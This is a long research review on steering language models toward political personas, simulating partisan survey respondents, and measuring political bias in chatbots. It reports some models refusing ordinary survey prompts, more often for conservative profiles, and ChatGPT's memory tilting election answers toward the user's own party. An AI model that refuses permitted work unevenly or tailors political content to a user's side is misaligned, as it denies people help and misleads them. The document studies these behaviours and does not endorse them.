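GPT-3.5, the most steerable model, almost always took the requested side, but its statements for a given persona made much the same point. Liu and colleagues measured how far apart a persona's statements were in meaning by converting each one into a list of numbers and averaging the distances between pairs. GPT-3.5 scored 0.186, while the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model with only supervised fine-tuning scored 0.535, although it followed its personas less reliably. Liu and colleagues also used a program that classifies whether one sentence implies another, and found that GPT-3.5's statements mostly implied each other.

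Finally, the researchers tested whether models were easier to steer toward the side they chose by default, which they measured by posing the original Pew questions in multiple-choice form without a persona. The side a model chose was also the side it was easier to steer toward 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance, and the multiple-choice probabilities explained only 1.8% of the variation in steerability. One reason may be that most steerability scores were high, which left little variation to explain. Even so, a ranking of attributes based on questionnaires may not hold for open-ended writing.

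### When the model has to supply the opinion

A survey question without a stated stance is a harder test, because the model must supply the named group's opinion itself. Santurkar and colleagues gave this test to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They chose 22 groups, such as Democrats, Hindus and people without a high-school diploma, and 500 OpinionQA questions on which the groups often disagree.

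All the models except the smallest, OpenAI's ada, came closer to a group's answers when the prompt named the group. The gains were modest even though the researchers used the best of three prompt formats for each question. They were also roughly equal across groups, so a model that matched a group poorly by default still matched it less well than other groups after steering.

Santurkar and colleagues report scores for individual groups. Averaging these scores within each attribute gives a ranking of the attributes for each model. The table shows the averages for three OpenAI models, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match. The first is a base model, and the other two had post-training.

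| Attribute | davinci (base) | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 0.844 | 0.807 | 0.759 |
| Party | 0.836 | 0.815 | 0.758 |
| Race | 0.857 | 0.816 | 0.750 |
| Religion | 0.831 | 0.811 | 0.745 |
| Region | 0.868 | 0.812 | 0.744 |
| Sex | 0.867 | 0.807 | 0.741 |
| Education | 0.865 | 0.809 | 0.737 |
| Income | 0.857 | 0.804 | 0.737 |

Religion, party and ideology are the three hardest attributes to steer the base model toward, while ideology and party are the two easiest for text-davinci-003. For text-davinci-002, the attributes differ too little for their order to matter much. The questions, groups and measure were the same for all three models, so the ranking depends on the model as well as the attribute.

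A likely explanation is the difference in how the models spread probability across answer options. Text-davinci-003 puts nearly all its probability on one option, as the earlier comparison of measures showed. Partisans tend to be more united on divisive questions than women or southerners are, so a model that gives a single answer has a smaller drop in score when it imitates partisans. A base model spreads its probability more widely, which suits broad groups whose members disagree. This would also explain why text-davinci-003 scores below the base model on every attribute, including party and ideology. Those two rank first for text-davinci-003 because its scores on the other attributes are even further below the base model's.

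An average can also hide large differences within an attribute. AI21's post-trained model, j1-grande-v2-beta, scored 0.848 for Democrats and 0.814 for Republicans, a larger difference than most of those between party and the other attributes in the same model.

### A low score for party

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) contains what looks like strong evidence that party is hard to steer toward. The paper is mainly about combining a large model with smaller community models, which helped most with party, but it also reports results for large models alone. It measures how often a model's top answer to an OpinionQA question matches the group's most common answer. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) matched 45.7% of the time for party, its lowest score on any attribute, compared with 53.1% on average.

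However, the prompt behind that figure named no group. It measures how well ChatGPT's default answers happen to match those of Democrats, Republicans and others. In a separate condition, the prompt added a sentence that assigned the attribute, in the form "In terms of", then the category, then "you are" and the group. The results for the two main models were:

| Attribute | ChatGPT, default | ChatGPT, group named | Llama 2 13B, default | Llama 2 13B, group named |
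|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 45.7% | 48.5% | 45.1% | 47.3% |
| Ideology | 50.3% | 49.9% | 44.9% | 45.7% |
| Religion | 54.6% | 48.5% | 42.1% | 42.2% |
| Race | 55.0% | 50.0% | 46.6% | 47.5% |
| Education | 53.3% | 48.0% | 48.9% | 48.6% |
| Income | 53.5% | 45.9% | 42.9% | 40.9% |
| Region | 53.2% | 51.8% | 44.1% | 49.4% |
| Sex | 53.1% | 47.9% | 46.2% | 47.2% |
| Average | 53.1% | 48.9% | 44.8% | 45.6% |

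When the prompt named the group, party was the only attribute on which ChatGPT improved. Its party score rose from the lowest of any attribute to near the average, leaving income lowest. Llama 2 13B also improved on party, by 2.2 points, though party had not been its weakest attribute. These results don't support the claim that party is unusually hard to steer toward.

The comparison is flawed because the prompts that named the group also told the model to reflect diverse values and perspectives. That instruction may be why ChatGPT did worse on the other attributes, since a model told to represent many views could move away from a group's most common one. But *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that most reward models also matched groups' opinions better when the prompt did not describe the group.

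### Why default answers fit parties badly

A simple calculation shows why party can have a low default score. Suppose that two groups have different top answers on a share *d* of the questions. A model that doesn't know which group it represents gives both the same answer, so on those questions it can match at most one of them. Its average match over the two groups therefore can't exceed

1 − *d*/2

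The more often two groups' top answers differ, the lower the best possible average score across both groups for a model that has no information about which group it is answering for. Hypothetically, if men and women had different top answers on 4% of questions, that score would be 98%, and if Democrats and Republicans differed on 40%, it would be 80%.

By the same calculation, naming the party could help the model recover up to 20 points in the invented example, while naming the sex could help it recover only two. Naming the sex can easily do harm. If men and women mostly agree, a model that changes its answer because the prompt includes "female" will usually change it from right to wrong. This could explain why ChatGPT's scores rose for party and fell for attributes whose groups have similar opinions, though the extra instruction about diversity could also have caused the losses.

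Santurkar and colleagues' default scores fit this account, at least for base models. Over the full set of questions, the base model davinci matched men and women almost equally well (0.790 and 0.787). It matched moderates (0.792) better than liberals (0.774) or conservatives (0.773), and independents better than members of either party. Groups in the middle have an advantage because their answers are close to the national average. Post-training can override this advantage. The post-trained model text-davinci-003 matched liberals best (0.721), followed by moderates (0.705) and conservatives (0.683).

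Closeness to the average doesn't explain Liu and colleagues' results, because their prompts stated the opinion and the models didn't have to guess it. The raw percentages from the two kinds of study also aren't comparable. In Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-4 matched each statement to one of two opposing stances, so a model writing irrelevant statements would score around 50%. Many OpinionQA questions have four or five options, so 45.7% is well above chance. Measuring how much the stated opinion matters would require testing the same models on the same groups and issues, with and without the stance in the prompt. Liu and colleagues removed the group label from some prompts but always kept the stance, so their study doesn't provide this comparison.

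### Attribute by attribute in newer models

More recent experiments mostly measure how far an attribute moves a model's answers, and they consistently show that politics moves them most. *Framing the Narrative* gives the clearest comparison. It used 2,700 invented user profiles that varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education. It placed a profile before questions from the national election surveys of the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and asked the model to answer on a five-point scale. Eight models gave enough usable answers for analysis, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen 3.6 27B.

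For each model, the researchers calculated partial eta-squared, the share of the variation in answers that an attribute explains once the variation explained by other factors is removed. Ideology's share was 0.102 for GPT-6 Luna, 0.176 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and between 0.124 and 0.370 for the six open models. No other attribute exceeded 0.019 in any model. The average answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and by 1.48 for Qwen.

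The profiles described the person asking, and the models were not instructed to adopt that person's views. An explicit persona might produce larger effects for every attribute. The comparison also favours ideology, because describing someone as a conservative states a political preference outright, while the model has to infer one from an age or a degree. The study did not vary religion or income, two of the attributes that scored lowest in the older results.

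Refusals make the results for commercial models harder to interpret. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of the profile prompts at the first attempt. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59%, even after retries, and failed more often when the profile suggested a conservative, so the researchers left it out of this part of the study. For the remaining models, ideology still had an effect when the researchers compared only questions that a model had answered for users of every ideology.

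*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025) also found that stating a party changed the output most. It compared GPT-4o's answers to election questions with and without a short statement about the user. "I am a Democrat" had a slightly larger effect than "I am a Republican", and "I am White" had the smallest. The study measured how much the answers changed in meaning, but not in which political direction.

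*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with personas that included age, gender, race, ideology and substance use. Ideology influenced the output most and gender least. Stating an attribute directly worked better than implying it through a name typical of a group. But the paper also reports that survey simulations became markedly worse when personas contained only age, gender, race and ideology. Ideology may therefore be the most influential single attribute but still not be enough to reproduce a person's opinions.

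### How much influence ideology ought to have

Ideology predicts many political opinions better than gender or age does, so an accurate model should respond to it more, though how much more is harder to determine. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared the influence of attributes in models with their influence among real people. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama 3 the profiles of respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. Each profile listed age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party, and the model answered the survey's questions as that person.

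The researchers calculated eta-squared, the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains, in the same way for people and models. It is zero if every group has the same average answer, and one if knowing the group is enough to know the answer. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real respondents and 60–69% among simulated ones. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for models.

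These were extreme cases. For a typical combination of question and attribute in the American survey, the models' share exceeded the human share by 3 to 10 percentage points. Still, the difference was consistently in this direction, and the most capable models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one, Llama 3.1 8B.

Models' strong response to political labels is therefore partly exaggeration. If a model treats "conservative" as nearly decisive, its answers will shift substantially when a prompt uses the word, and they may match the most common conservative answer more often than before. The model will also give too few answers in which a conservative disagrees with other conservatives. The models in Liu and colleagues' 2024 study sometimes made a similar mistake by giving a political label more weight than an opinion stated in the prompt.

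## How closely a steered model resembles real partisans

A model can shift in the requested direction every time and still exaggerate the influence of party, so testing whether it represents a party's supporters requires data about real partisans. Researchers have compared models with real partisans on the spread of answers within a party, the emotional and moral tone of their writing, and the distance between the parties. Models fail to match real partisans on all three, although part of the error in the spread comes from how researchers extract the answers.

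### The spread of answers within a party

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) tested five models on three sets of questions. The first set had 100 questions from OpinionQA, with answers from Democrats, Republicans, men, women, and Black and white Americans. The second had 100 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, with answers grouped by country. For the third, 346 people rated how likely they were to read books from a list of 235, so that answers could be compared by party and sex on a subject that is not openly political.

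The researchers steered the models with either a persona prompt, which asked for an answer from a group such as Democrats, or a few-shot prompt, which added the group's real answer distributions for the five most similar questions. They obtained each model's answer distribution in three ways: reading the probabilities of the answer letters, as OpinionQA does; having the model write a sequence of 30 answers; and asking it to state the percentages.

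The score is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TV = ½ Σ |p − q|

In the earlier example of a group that splits 50/30/20, Model A, which puts everything on the first option, scores 0.50, and Model B, which splits 40/45/15, scores 0.15. Lower is better. Averaged over the question sets, groups and steering methods, the results were:

| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Answer-letter probabilities |
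|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every option the same probability scores 0.363, so the answer-letter probabilities did worse than treating all options as equally likely. A simpler experiment suggests why. The researchers told a model how often a biased coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's probabilities for heads and tails were far from the odds it was given, though it could state those odds correctly and write a sequence of flips in about the right proportions.

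A model may therefore have learned something about disagreement within a group even if its answer probabilities are lopsided. Lopsided probabilities still matter for simulation, because a simulated respondent's answer is usually drawn from them. Meister and colleagues recommend asking the model for percentages and using a separate random sampler to draw answers from those percentages.

Few-shot prompts matched real partisans better than persona prompts did for every model except GPT-3.5. In the book ratings, models given a Democrat persona assigned "very likely to read" an average probability of 25%, while real Democrats chose it 12% of the time. For "very unlikely", the figures were 13% and 33%. The real examples in the few-shot prompts greatly reduced this stereotype of Democrats as keen readers.

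GPT-4's stated percentages scored 0.204 on the OpinionQA and book questions, better than the 0.250 for crowdworkers who guessed the same distributions. Outperforming crowdworkers is a low standard, because people can be poor judges of the other party. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Republicans averaged 3.73 on a five-point scale of environmental attitudes, but Democrats guessed 2.16. Republicans were much closer about Democrats, guessing 3.96 when the actual average was 4.15.

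### Training on survey results

Training on thousands of real distributions might help more than putting five in a prompt. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, trained base models on about 70,000 pairs covering 22 groups, each matching a group and a Pew question with the group's distribution of answers. The training minimised KL(group‖model), the same kind of divergence used to calculate the Jensen-Shannon distance. This divergence is largest when a model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people chose. It would be infinite for Model A, which gives zero probability to answers that half the group gave, and about 0.05 for Model B, using natural logarithms. The training therefore pushes a model to give probability to a party's minority opinions as well as its most common one.

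Suh and colleagues then tested the models on OpinionQA questions from polls they had left out of the training. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between Llama 2 7B's answers and each group's real answers. The last column gives the error that would remain from survey sampling alone.

| Group | Prompt only | After training | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.172 | 0.099 | 0.016 |
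| Republicans | 0.196 | 0.105 | 0.019 |
| Independents | 0.155 | 0.093 | 0.016 |
| Very liberal | 0.202 | 0.111 | 0.025 |
| Very conservative | 0.208 | 0.107 | 0.026 |

The error fell by 42% for Democrats and 46% for Republicans, but it was still five or six times the sampling error. The gains carried over to questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. Adding training data would reduce the error only slowly. A quarter of the training set produced about three-quarters of the improvement, and the researchers estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data to reduce its error from 0.096 to 0.07.

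To check whether the models had only learned what survey answers look like in general, the researchers compared each education group's real answers with the model's predictions under every education label. Before training, the label made little difference to how well the predictions matched. After training, the predictions matched best under the group's own label or a neighbouring one, even for education levels absent from the training data.

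### Emotional and moral tone

Two people can express the same opinion very differently. One supporter of mask mandates may write with pride and another with grief. He, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared tweets generated by 36 models with real tweets about COVID-19 and abortion. They inferred each Twitter user's ideology from the news outlets the user shared. The models generated 2,000 tweets on each topic for each type of prompt (neutral, liberal or conservative). Classifiers then scored human and model tweets for 11 emotions and for moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. The alignment score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two sets of scores.

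Naming an ideology in the prompt changed the tone of most instruction-tuned models but had almost no effect on nearly all base models. On COVID-19, eight of the 12 instruction-tuned models moved closer in tone to the group named, but all 12 still sounded more like liberals than conservatives whichever side the prompt named, and the size of the difference barely changed. On abortion, the models' default tone was not significantly closer to either side, and steering had less effect.

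Real liberals and conservatives also resembled each other in tone more than nearly any steered model resembled either group. So a model writing as a conservative usually sounded less like real conservatives than real liberals did.

Much of this mismatch has little to do with ideology. On mask mandates, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B wrote with far more optimism and less anger and disgust than people on either side. The conservative prompt made their tone more negative, which may be why it often brought models closer to liberals as well as conservatives. He et al. interpret this as an association between conservatives and negative emotion. The same classifiers scored human and model tweets, so their errors should affect the comparison less than the absolute scores.

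The base models may also have failed because the prompts were short, as the researchers acknowledge. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) gave base models much longer prompts. These were invented life stories written as interviews, averaging about 2,500 tokens. A second model rejected passages that contradicted earlier ones.

Kang and colleagues tested whether a model answers as a party member would or as an outsider imagines one would, so they used questions on which partisans misjudge each other, such as whether the other party's supporters would subvert democracy. Long stories in the prompt brought the model's answers up to 87% closer to the human distributions than earlier methods did. Both the length and the consistency of the stories mattered, so base models can apparently take on a partisan identity if the prompt develops it at length.

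### Exaggerated differences between the parties

*Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) measured how far apart models place Democrats and Republicans. It used questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey in which members of both parties had placed themselves on scales, such as one running from government to private health insurance. Six models and human respondents estimated where each party stood.

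If the real averages are R for Republicans and D for Democrats, the estimate for Republicans is

estimate = R + γ(R − D)

An accurate estimate has a γ of zero, and a positive γ means the estimate exaggerates a real difference. If Republicans average 5 and Democrats average 3, a γ of 0.5 for both parties gives estimates of 6 and 2, which doubles the gap from two points to four.

The models often exaggerated more than the human guessers did. Warning the models about stereotypes, or asking them to revise or explain their answers, only partly reduced the exaggeration. One weakness is that the question was about "the Democratic Party", whose politicians may be more extreme than its voters. The comparison with human guessers is fairer because the guessers answered the same question.

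Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, avoided this problem by having models answer as individuals, each with a real respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The table shows the results as multiples of the human value, so 1 is a perfect match. The ranges cover three American surveys, but GPT-6.1 Sol was tested on only one of them.

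| Measure | Qwen 3.8 27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the parties | 1.4–1.8 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.2 |
| Share of variation that party explains | 2.5–3.2 | 3.2–4.3 | 7.6 |
| Spread within a party | 0.83–0.91 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.41 |
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.6–2.4 | 2.0–3.2 | 4.6 |

The last row matters because, as political scientists have long found, only the most politically engaged people have consistent views across issues. Others form opinions issue by issue, so a real voter's view on climate policy is a poor predictor of the same voter's view on veterans' health care. The simulated voters were much more predictable. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme on every measure, so using a more advanced model did not solve the problem. However, GPT-6.1 Sol answered all the questions in one reply, which may have encouraged consistency.

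Models also attribute political opinions to people whose party the prompt never mentions. In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025) gave eight models the Political Compass Test with personas defined by gender, ethnicity, country or language. They call the resulting shifts from the models' default answers "explicit stereotypes". To find implicit stereotypes, they removed the persona and asked the questions in another language.

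The persona "person of white ethnicity" moved Gemini 2.0 Flash's economic score from −0.81 to −0.20 on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), while the two Llama models' scores hardly changed with any ethnicity. Describing Gemini 2.0 Flash as a French speaker changed its scores by less than 0.03, but asking the questions in French moved it 0.24 toward the economic right and 0.22 toward authority.

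Löhr and colleagues conclude that implicit stereotypes are often stronger than explicit ones, though both went in the same direction in most models. The study compared models only with their own defaults, not with answers from French speakers or white respondents, so it can't distinguish a stereotype from an accurate guess. Forcing models to agree or disagree also makes small changes look large, since the smallest common shifts, about 0.08 on the economic scale and 0.04 on the social scale, seem to come from a single changed answer.

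### Why more randomness is a poor remedy

Bang and colleagues tried to make the members of a simulated party less alike by making their answers more random, adding instructions to be diverse, and giving them longer life stories. All three methods weakened the excessive correlations, but largely by making each simulated person inconsistent. When Qwen answered twice as the same persona, it took opposite sides of an issue 15–18% of the time, compared with 8% for real respondents interviewed ten days apart.

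The researchers' alternative gives each persona lasting differences from its party. A prompt might describe a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics and is somewhat more conservative than other Democrats on climate. Less engaged personas differ from their party more often. The researchers assign these traits at random, then adjust the answers to match each party's totals in a separate human sample.

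On the main survey, when Qwen's answers were 90% as consistent as people's, this approach reduced the error in the correlations to 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 between two human samples. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a plain instruction to hold mixed views had a lower error (1.91) than this approach (2.22).

A simulation can also match the totals for each question while combining answers in ways that real people don't. Suppose half of a group answers yes to two questions and the other half answers no to both. If half of the simulated people answer yes only to the first question and the other half answer yes only to the second, the simulation reproduces the 50/50 split on each question, but none of its simulated people answers like anyone in the real group.

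Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured how closely simulated respondents resemble real ones. They treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and found the distance from each real respondent to the nearest simulated one. They then divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the same figure among real respondents, so a score of 1 means the simulated sample matches real respondents as closely as a second human sample would.

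Six language models scored between 1.28 and 1.37 on the 2024 American National Election Studies. A baseline that drew every answer independently from the group's real totals, without trying to make each simulated person's answers fit together, scored 1.25. A statistical model that also reproduced the correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.09. Both baselines had the advantage of being built from the real answers, but the language models still scored 1.18–1.23 after Kumagae and Kaneko corrected their totals to match the human ones.

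### The case for and against simulated partisans

Supporters mostly propose simulation as a cheap pilot for a survey. Suh and colleagues suggest using it to try out questions, decide which groups need larger samples and test the analysis before paying human participants. A pilot can tolerate some error, and models get some aggregate results right.

The best recent evidence comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), whose later revision uses Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate 1,052 American adults. On 92 questions related to ideology, simulations from demographic profiles leaned only 0.03 standard deviations too liberal. In five experiments, simulations that used participants' interviews and survey answers produced effect sizes that correlated at 0.92 with the real ones.

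The same study shows how much a short profile leaves out:

| Measure | Demographic profile | Interview and survey answers | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that match the person's own | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% (two weeks later) |
| Spread of answers | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

Always choosing the sample's most common answer would match participants' answers 59.3% of the time, so the demographic profiles, which included political orientation, added about one percentage point. The richer simulations were much more accurate, but each needed a two-hour interview and a survey, for which Park and colleagues paid participants $60. Training a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 27B, on other participants' interviews and answers raised accuracy to 75.2%. The same training with demographic profiles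 alone reached only 62.2%.

The case against using steered models in place of real partisans is strongest when researchers treat the simulated answers as measurements. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) examined GPT-3.5's estimates of how warmly partisans rate various social and political groups. Intervals that should have contained the true average 85% of the time contained it only 3% of the time. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but newer ones can also make results look too precise when they understate disagreement. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated respondents' answers to World Values Survey questions had only 23–24% of the spread of real people's answers.

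Even a pilot can mislead researchers who use it to choose a study's sample size. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size. Overestimating an effect by a factor of 8.2, the median for demographic profiles in Park and colleagues' experiments, would suggest a sample about 1/67 of the size needed.

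## Instructions, memory and defaults in public chatbots

Most of the studies described so far reached models through an API, the interface that developers sell to programmers. People who open ChatGPT or Grok use a finished product. The developer can steer its answers through training and the system prompt, and users can steer them through requests, such as asking for a speech against a wealth tax. A memory feature, which carries details from earlier conversations into new ones, can also shift the answers without anyone asking.

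An October 2026 test shows how far a product can differ from the model inside it. Convovo, a research and design studio, used the API to ask GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 US races, three times per race. The models could search the web and were instructed to name one candidate without hedging. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports the counts in *AI也有政黨傾向？*. GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of the 1,111 answers where it picked a major-party candidate (97%), while Grok chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038 (92%). GPT refused 313 times and Grok 375.

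The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) includes OpenAI's reply that the test does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Web search may also have influenced the picks, since a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in Grok's search results for 39% of its answers. When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, compared with 43 for GPT. Because the follow-up made both changes at once, it can't show which one made Grok refuse.

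### Memory during the 2026 midterms

In laboratory tests, models change their answers when a user mentions a political party. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton University field audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project, provides the best evidence on what happens when the user's politics appear only in past conversations.

Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, the project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting intentions, which the researchers never passed to ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent questions through each participant's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Some questions were factual, such as where Ohio's Senate candidates stood on corporate corruption. Others named a concern, such as the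 cost of living, and asked whom to vote for.

Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received all four answers to a question together, in random order, with no indication of which had used memory.

ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing about the user changes, so the researchers had to separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation. Suppose a user's two answers with memory both score −2, and the two without it score 0 and −1. The average gap between an answer with memory and one without is 1.5 points, but the two answers without memory differ from each other by one point, so the effect of memory is the remaining half a point.

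In the audit, this effect averaged 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Turning memory on also moved answers toward the participant's own party, for both Democrats and Republicans, by an average of 0.10 standard deviations.

By the same conversion, 0.10 standard deviations is about 0.08 points, far smaller than the shifts that explicit personas produce. But the average would be the same if one answer in 36 moved by three points and the others didn't move at all. In one of the project's examples, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it, and the second answer recommended the Democratic candidate. Moving toward the user's side can also make an answer more balanced, as in another example, where an Ohio Republican concerned about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and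 0 with it.

Only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers made an outright recommendation. Both came with memory on, but with only two cases, chance alone would produce that result about a quarter of the time. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources and think the slant comes from what the answers emphasise. However, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes a passage from the researchers' post that describes significant differences in structure, including in citations of government websites.

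The analysis is preliminary. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a repost nine days later, gives the same figures and warns that they may change as the researchers refine their methods and data. The audit may also understate personalisation, because ChatGPT often has access to a user's full name and approximate location even with memory off.

### Default answers in Sweden and the United States

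Memory moves answers away from a default, and two tests from 2026 seem to disagree about where that default lies. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models ahead of Sweden's parliamentary election in September. The team, led by Chalmers University of Technology, took 97 proposals from three voting advice applications, added ten issues of its own, and inserted all 107 into 77 IssueBench writing requests translated into Swedish. Each combination had a neutral, a positive and a negative version, making 148,302 prompts across the six models.

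Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each text on a scale that the researchers converted to run from +2 (wholly supportive of the proposal) to −2 (wholly opposed). Human coders have not finished checking its labels. A model's position on a proposal is the average score of its texts in response to the neutral prompts. On introducing a third legal gender, for example, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 wholly supportive texts, one mostly supportive, 25 balanced, 17 mostly opposed and 20 wholly opposed. Its position was

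(11 × 2 + 1 − 17 − 20 × 2) / 74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok also scored higher than the others on support for deporting people with dual citizenship (+1.55 versus +0.68) and for prison sentences for children (+1.40 versus +0.63).

The researchers also compared the models' positions with those of the eight parties in parliament. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but Grok was almost exactly as close to the conservative Moderates, and none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. Chalmers University of Technology's press release on the study, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), presents Grok as the exception.

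A Washington Post test from June 2026, reported in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), found much clearer leanings. The newspaper put more than two dozen political questions to six models, with a limit of 30 words per answer. A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Asked about *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court decision that loosened limits on corporate election spending, OpenAI's model answered that it should be overturned. The models from Google and Anthropic each presented opposing views.

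The table compares the five developers that appear in both tests. The American percentages come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The Swedish columns count the issues on which at least half of a model's texts were balanced or wholly supportive.

| Developer | Sweden: mostly balanced | Sweden: mostly wholly supportive | US: only left-leaning arguments |
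|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 77 of 107 | 2 of 107 | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 11 of 107 | 38 of 107 | 70% |
| Anthropic | 31 of 107 | 21 of 107 | 43% |
| xAI (Grok) | 9 of 107 | 50 of 107 | 40% |
| Google | 43 of 107 | 27 of 107 | 7% |

Both tests used DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, so differences between model versions can't fully explain the different results, and the task explains more. The Swedish prompts named a proposal and asked for a text about it, and models tended to write in favour of whatever was proposed. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender, but also +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, a conservative demand. Support for proposals from both sides averages out near the middle. Even the paper's example of a neutral prompt, translated into English, requests an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. Chalkidis found the same weakness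 in IssueBench's fill-in-the-blank prompts.

The scoring also makes the Swedish results look more centrist. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score zero on every proposal. Its distance from a party would depend only on how strongly the party felt, because complete agreement (+2) and complete disagreement (−2) are equally far from zero. GPT came fairly close to this case. The Washington Post's method has the opposite effect, since an answer with a single left-leaning argument and no counterargument counts as entirely left-leaning.

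Anthropic objected that the test, which limited answers to 30 words, doesn't reflect how most people use its products and that Claude usually has more space for context. But Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers under the same limit, so the limit alone doesn't explain why the other models took a side.

What counts as left-leaning also differs between countries. The Washington Post counted support for single-payer health care as left-leaning, while Bruinsma and colleagues note that Sweden is generally to the left of the United States on taxation and welfare. In the American version of the writing test, Röttger and colleagues found that all ten models they tested agreed more with Democratic than Republican voters on a subset of issues. The same text could therefore be centrist in Sweden and left-leaning in the United States.

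### What developers aim for

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to make ChatGPT's default as neutral as possible and to offer personalisation because people disagree about what "neutral" means. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) turns a similar aim, "objective by default", into a test of about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics, each in five versions that range from charged liberal wording to charged conservative wording. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (unbiased) to 1 on five faults:

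- dismissing the user's political view;
- amplifying that view;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one side when the user hasn't asked for that;
- refusing to answer without a valid reason.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions distorted the answers most. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. That figure is low partly because few questions to ChatGPT are politically slanted, as OpenAI acknowledges. It is therefore a poor measure of bias in the answers to political questions. The evaluation also left out web search. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings of the Washington Post test.

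Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether a model helps both sides equally well, using 1,350 pairs of prompts that make matching requests from opposing perspectives. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score for even-handedness. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

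A model can score high on the test and still lean politically. The test mostly measures how evenly a model responds to requests from each side, while the Washington Post measured which side a model took when nobody had requested one. For example, a model could write equally good essays for and against the death penalty but oppose it when a user simply asks about it.

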